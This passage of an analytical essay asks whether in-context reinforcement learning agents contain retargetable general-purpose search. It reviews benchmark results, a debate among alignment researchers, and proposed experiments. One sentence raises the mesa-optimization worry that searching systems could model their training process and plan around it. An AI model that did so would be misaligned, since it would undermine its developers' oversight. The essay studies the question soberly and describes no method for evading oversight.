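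The coverage rule doesn't account for the BFM that trained on several shuffles of ColorGrid, because coverage can't help an agent whose inputs don't show which environment it is in. This BFM had experience of every shuffle, but it chose each action from its current observation and goal, which did not identify the shuffle.

Grigsby and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on Meta-World, with the same robot arm and method throughout. MetaBFM was nearly perfect on six ML1 tests, each of which hides variations of a single skill, but failed on the five skills that ML45 holds out. In the ML1 tests, what changed at test time had also varied during training.

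There is a risk of calling a task covered only because the agent succeeded at it. OmniRL never trained on Frozen Lake, but Frozen Lake amounts to a table of transitions and rewards, as did every world it trained on, so someone could call it covered or uncovered depending on the result. The judgement has to be based on the training generator and made before anyone runs the test, which is why the table marks OmniRL "partly" and the count excludes it.

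Designers can also broaden coverage by passing observations and actions through random projections, which turns a few environments into a vast number of tasks. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this method, noting that most earlier meta-RL agents had adapted only within a small range of similar tasks, usually with the same observations and actions. Kirsch and colleagues, who consider a broad range of training tasks necessary for generalisation, use it too. But the GLA's small gains on other robots suggest that training on many random projections of one robot body helps less than training on a variety of bodies.

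An agent can also succeed on new rewards but fail in new environments, or the reverse. The BFM in a single ColorGrid environment handled every reward in the test, but its performance collapsed when the number of environments increased. The meta-RL walker adapted to bodies it had never controlled but did not respond to a reward for walking backward. Neither ability is a by-product of the other, so in-context reinforcement learners can't all be described as adapting to new goals but not to new environments.

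### Why training leaves the gap

Grigsby and colleagues remark that training gives a meta-RL agent an incentive to learn a narrow prior over rewards. In the four-by-four grid with the missing block, for example, an agent that treats all 16 cells alike finds a training goal on visit 8.5 on average, while an agent that considers only the 12 familiar cells finds it on visit 6.5.

A third agent could search the 12 familiar cells first and then try the other four. It would score exactly as well in training as an agent that gives up after 12, because both would find every training goal within those 12 cells. The outer loop would therefore not favor either one. Whether the trained network has a sensible fallback depends on the kinds of solution that training tends to find when several score equally well, and much of the argument about search is about this tendency.

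### What Wentworth's definition permits

In his post on general-purpose search, Wentworth (johnswentworth) wrote that heuristics "tend to be environment-dependent but relatively goal-agnostic". He made a similar claim in the comments on his earlier post about retargeting the search, where Rohin Shah objected that the heuristics of A* are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". Wentworth replied that he expected a trained search to include general methods for generating heuristics, together with "some hard-coded environment-specific (but not goal-specific) heuristics".

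Wentworth's reason is that different goals in the same environment run into the same constraints. Someone with a crowded calendar benefits from picking a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the shops. Someone with plenty of free time gains little from doing so, which means the heuristic's usefulness depends on the person's circumstances and hardly at all on their goal.

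This suggests a test for trained agents, though Wentworth did not apply it to them. An agent that fails in an unfamiliar environment may still contain a general-purpose search, since its heuristics may not fit that environment. But an agent that fails to follow a new reward in an environment it knows well lacks the property that matters, which is the ability to pursue a different goal it is given.

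Wentworth's definition of search leaves out gathering information, building models and carrying out plans, so an agent that never finds the reward has failed at exploration, which is little evidence about its planning. Navigation with a reward at every distance from the goal is therefore a better test than navigation with a reward only near the goal. The definition also requires only that search work for a fairly broad range of goals, so one failure on a strange reward is weak evidence against it. An agent might also contain a working search process but fail because it cannot infer the goal from rewards. That failure would show that the whole agent cannot be retargeted through reward, but not that it contains no search.

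Even with these allowances, several agents do badly. RL² in the navigation tests and meta-RL in Wind failed despite receiving informative rewards at every step in familiar physics. The walker's failure is weaker evidence because its training never varied the reward.

An agent can pass the test without searching. Within a single environment, a BFM can pursue a wide range of new rewards, but it acts directly on the fitted goal without comparing plans. Its range is also less neutral than training on random goals might suggest. Grigsby and colleagues note that designers now usually draw practice goals from the features of recently visited states, which in effect trains the agent to reach particular states. The Sokoban network builds and revises plans, but its goal is always to get boxes onto targets, so an agent can also search without being retargetable.

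Some of Wentworth's readers thought his definition blurred this difference. Oliver Sourbut pointed out that it seems to include matrix inversion for least-squares problems, and reserved "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them. His objection is relevant to BFMs, which fit their goals by least squares. Another reader complained that even a lookup table would qualify. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. On this account, whether a method qualifies depends mostly on the range of goals it can handle and much less on how it reaches the answer.

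### The case for search within a domain

The best evidence for this view comes from networks whose methods suit their environment and work for any goal in it. The networks that Fang and Rajan trained seem to follow a direction in open grids and to mark the turns in tree-shaped mazes. Each method would fail in the other kind of space, but in its own it works wherever the reward is. This closely matches Wentworth's description, except that every goal in these experiments is a place.

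There is also a theoretical reason to expect training to produce search. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argues that in diverse environments, heuristics fixed during training have to work for every task instance, whereas search can find the best action for each one as it arises. This advantage matters more when an agent often faces entirely new situations. Commenting on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis thought the pressure toward search would be strongest on agents that must handle entirely new environments, and Wentworth agreed that his post had left this out. OmniRL's training applies something like this pressure, since it gives every world a new table.

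Wentworth also expects training to favour solutions that need few parameters, and one short procedure that handles many goals can replace many separate procedures. He expects search to use itself to solve subproblems, too. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint. An agent could therefore benefit from a retargetable search even if its final goal never changed.

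Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, but the post persuaded him to take the idea that it does much more seriously. He was persuaded by the existence of general methods for generating heuristics. However, he thought the argument from recursion applied mainly to recurrent networks. He rejected the argument from compactness because, as he understood it, training with weight decay favours small weights, which need not mean a short program. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short programs might turn out to be nearly equivalent.

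The Sokoban planner is recurrent, as Vendrov would expect, while Fang and Rajan's transformer seems to prepare its answer in advance and look it up. Two networks trained on different tasks can't confirm Vendrov's idea. Craftax counts against the argument from subgoals, because the game is full of them and Bush, who also used a transformer, still found no long-range planner that he could redirect.

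### Shah's doubts and Wentworth's replies

Shah granted that a network might compare some plans, ten or even a million, but he objected that most of the work is deciding which plans to consider.

A small calculation shows the force of this. Suppose that each proposed plan is good with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ proposals is good is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

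If $p$ is one in a million, a million proposals give a 63% chance of at least one success. If good heuristics raise $p$ to 0.1, ten proposals give a 65% chance, so the heuristics replace a hundred-thousand-fold increase in search. If the goal then changes and the heuristics served only the old one, so that $p$ falls back to one in a million, ten proposals give a 0.001% chance, however faithfully the agent evaluates them. If the heuristics serve most goals in the environment, $p$ stays near 0.1 and the chance of success barely changes.

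The disagreement is about what the heuristics depend on. Shah described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. One formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. The other consists entirely of search, with a single goal built in. Shah saw no reason why gradient descent would not fill the second system's search with heuristics for that goal.

Wentworth said he meant roughly the system with a subroutine. Shah then asked what engineers would replace, since something in such a system must decide what to search for. Wentworth answered that they would change only the goal of the "outermost call", leaving the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah found this design plausible and accepted that his argument about a single goal did not clearly apply to it. He still thought real systems would rely mainly on what they had learned about their training domains, and that search would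 play a minor part.

Shah expected goal-specific heuristics in agents trained on one reward function, as the Craftax agent, the Sokoban network and the meta-RL walker were. An agent meta-trained on thousands of reward functions would do badly on most of them if it specialised in one, so its heuristics should suit the whole set. The ColorGrid results fit this, since meta-RL overfitted when trained on a few rewards and generalised when trained on many rewards and environments. But the heuristics only have to suit the rewards in the set, as the missing quadrant in Wind shows.

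In Yan and colleagues' planner, the search and its heuristic can be seen as separate parts, which is rare. The planner scores each predicted outcome with a network that estimates its distance from any given goal image. Because this network takes the goal as an input, it is the kind of heuristic Wentworth describes, learned in certain environments and usable for many goals there. In KeyDoor, a second test environment, the agent must collect a key to open a door while hidden rules rotate, reflect or bounce its movements. Yan and colleagues trained some models on single rules and some combinations of rules, then tested them on new combinations.

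The planner reached nearly 100% success in KeyDoor at the larger training budgets when it had exact distances and an exact reading of each predicted state. It did worse with the learned scoring, although the world model and search settings were the same. The quality of the evaluation limited the planner more than the search did, which is close to Shah's point. But the comparison changed both the distances and the reading of states, so the learned distances may not account for the whole gap. The designers also built the search and gave the scoring network its goal input, so the result can't show that ordinary training would separate the search from the scoring.

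Wentworth's best example of a retargetable search is a person, Benito, whose job has included building a prototype office, resolving neighbours' complaints and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. Wentworth notes that Benito did most of the things on a longer list only once, and still did them decently. Under Shah's questioning, Wentworth conceded that most people mostly act out of habit and seldom use this ability. This makes his view harder to refute, because an agent that fails a single test might have a search and not have used it. A fair test therefore has to give the agent time and a reason to stop relying on habit.

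### The case for task inference

On the opposing view, the agent has learned a stock of behaviours and uses rewards to pick one. This needs no planner and explains why many agents adapt so quickly. It also predicts that an agent will do something familiar but wrong when nothing in its stock fits, which often happens. VariBAD followed its old path to the left when the goals were on the right. Vintix II, trained on closing a door inward, scored far below random play on closing one outward. On Meta-World, MetaBFM's reward-following mode largely repeated its first attempt from one episode to the next, while its exploration mode kept reaching new parts of the table.

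Sam Marks makes a similar argument in *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*. If returning to a rewarded spot is enough to produce the learning curves that Laskin and colleagues reported for Dark Room, the curves give no reason to assume a more complex mechanism.

Goal-conditioned competence can still be broad. MetaBFM's zero-shot mode has this kind of competence and a better way of inferring the goal, and it succeeded in Wind where meta-RL did not. An agent that has practised moving to every part of its world may not need search to reach any of them, which would be enough for many practical purposes.

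The view is harder to apply to agents that learn something no training task contained. Yan and colleagues held out pairs of mechanisms because success on a familiar mechanism could come from recognising it. They also reassigned the actions among the recorded transitions, so that actions no longer matched their outcomes. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 40.2%, and the planner's success fell from 42.3% to 7.4%, about the same as with no context. Reversing the order of intact transitions changed nothing. The model was using what each action had done. It had never trained on two mechanisms at once, so it had no single stored answer to retrieve.

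A defender could say that the model recognised two familiar mechanisms and combined them. Nine mechanisms make 36 pairs, so even a model that only combines mechanisms it recognises gets much more from training than a list of nine answers. But this reply stretches the word "recognise". If an agent can infer any combination of enough parts, little difference remains between identifying its world and learning about it. OmniRL is a stronger case, because after training on 128,000 worlds it gained as much from experience in new worlds as in old ones.

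### Learning and control without search

Abram Demski asked why search should be the standard at all. The discussion of mesa-optimization had been limited to processes that select among possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski wrote that excluding control "isn't obviously right".

Demski returned to the question after the debate about RL² agents. He accepted that systems that search may be the most worrying, since they could model the process that trained them and plan around it. A thermostat-like collection of heuristics seems less dangerous. A network that has learned to learn falls between the two. It may adapt to situations its designers did not foresee even if it never compares plans.

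He illustrated the idea with weather. If rain always lasts two days, a network that predicts the second day has learned a fact. But suppose that longer rainy spells make further rain more likely, and that this tendency drifts over time. To predict well, the network must then keep adjusting to recent evidence, and eventually its fixed weights implement something like a general learning procedure.

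A formula can do the same on a small scale. Say that the chance of rain after a rainy day is unknown and could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If $k$ of the last $n$ rainy days led to more rain, the best prediction is

$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 2}.$$

The formula gives 0.67 after three out of four and 0.74 after 30 out of 40. It never changes, but its predictions approach the true rate as evidence accumulates, so it learns without searching and without a goal.

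Demski distinguished learning a task from locating one that the system already knows. Drawing on an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist, he doubted that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned arithmetic from the examples in its prompt. He thought it more likely that GPT-3 used the examples to identify arithmetic as the task. He considered the boundary between the two fuzzy and expected larger systems to move towards real learning. Shah agreed that any intelligent policy trained by RL would have to learn while it runs.

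In these terms, an RL² agent on familiar bandits is near the locating end, and OmniRL is much nearer the learning end. It is still unclear how far a fixed network can go toward learning, since *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* raises objections and OmniRL plateaued early on the pendulum.

### A matter of degree

Vendrov suggested treating search as a continuum, where a program is more search-like the more it enumerates actions and evaluates their consequences. Human problem-solving is not very search-like by this standard, because people may consider only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth considers it a central example of search because people can apply it to so many problems. They agree about what people do but disagree about whether search should be defined by its method or by the range of problems it can be applied to.

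Breadth is also a matter of degree. Networks with OmniRL's design gained more from experience in new worlds when they had trained on more worlds, and no obvious line separates the networks that memorise from those that learn. MIER's performance likewise got worse as goals moved further from the training goals, without a sudden drop at the edge of the training range.

Some failures may also be due more to the amount of training than to the kind of agent. Polubarov and colleagues point out that Vintix II had less than one token of training data per parameter, whereas studies of large language models recommend about 20. Its roughly 710 million recorded steps came from only 209 tasks. A larger version might do better on new skills, though adding more recordings of the same 45 arm skills would help less than adding more skills.

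This view is useful only if it specifies what varies, because "somewhat general" fits almost any result. These cases need at least two scales, one for the breadth of goals and one for the breadth of environments, because the BFM and the meta-RL walker are each broad on the scale where the other is narrow. Neither scale measures how the agent computes its actions.

### Observations that would separate the views

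Four kinds of observation could distinguish these accounts. The middle column describes the kind of learner Demski had in mind, which adjusts its estimates of what brings reward without planning ahead.

| Observation | Search within a domain | Learning without search | Task inference with practised skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward far outside the trained range, in a well-known environment | Competent once the goal is clear | Competent after trial and error | Falls back on familiar behaviour |
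| A reward that changes after the agent has learned the dynamics | The new goal costs little | The agent relearns what pays | Quick only for familiar goals |
| More computation before each action | Helps, especially with new goals | Little gain | Little gain |
| A swapped goal representation | The same skills serve new goals | May find no separate goal to swap | Works for practised goals |

The navigation, Wind and XLand-MiniGrid tests use rewards outside the trained range, and their results are evidence against a general search in those agents. The Walker test also uses rewards outside the trained range, but its agent saw no variety of rewards in training. Vintix II's new goal positions and most of the Dark Room goals probably lie inside the range, so success on them is consistent with all three accounts. AdA and the MechanismGrid planner receive their goals directly, so they can't show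 how an agent would infer one. MetaBFM's success with hidden gripper positions gives some evidence about how an agent infers a goal, though the arm had already practised reaching every target.

Changing the reward partway through would measure how much of an agent's knowledge is independent of its goal. Let $T_{\text{new}}$ be the number of steps the agent needs to master a goal from an empty context, and $T_{\text{switch}}$ the number it needs after it has learned the same environment under a different goal. The saving is

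$$S = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{switch}}}{T_{\text{new}}}.$$

If a goal takes 1,000 steps from scratch and 200 after the switch, the saving is 80%. An agent that keeps pursuing its old goal could take more steps than it would from scratch, making the saving negative. The second goal should be of a kind that training never rewarded, so that familiarity with such goals can't explain the saving.

Few of the cases come close to this design. OpTI-BFM followed a walker's changing target speed, but its designers wrote the procedure that updates the goal. MetaBFM benefited from exploring before it switched to zero-shot mode, but its designers also chose when it switched. The language model on Frozen Lake coped with sudden map changes, though these moved the holes as well as the goal. RL² agents handled bandits with drifting payoffs, but bandits have no dynamics to carry over.

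It is harder to test whether extra computation helps, because most of these networks spend a fixed amount on each action. The Sokoban network provides the best evidence. Its decoded plans improved when it had to stand still, which shows deliberation, but about a familiar goal. Yan and colleagues varied the computation used in training and kept the planner's search settings fixed, so their scaling results do not measure the value of more search. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score even with reasoning turned off, so reasoning had little room to improve it. A harder set of hidden goals would make any benefit easier to see.

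Researchers have changed a target in the maze agent and switched subgoals in Kobayashi's networks, but Bush's attempt to steer the Craftax agent through its activations failed. A BFM's goal vector is easy to replace because its designers built it in. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that keeping the estimate of this vector outside the policy's weights may explain why MetaBFM went on improving long after the length of its training trials. The equivalent experiment on an RL² agent would be to copy whatever part of its memory represents the goal from one run into another with the same dynamics. If the agent then used its knowledge of the new run's surroundings to reach the copied goal, including a goal it had never practised, the case for a separable target would be much stronger.

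A single experiment could combine all four. Designers would train an agent on many dynamics and many rewards, leaving out one family of goals, and let it explore a new environment without any reward. They would then reward a goal from the omitted family, vary how long the agent may compute before it acts, and replace its goal once it succeeds. MechanismGrid has most of the parts for this, but designers would have to replace its planner with an agent that learned for itself what to do with a reward.
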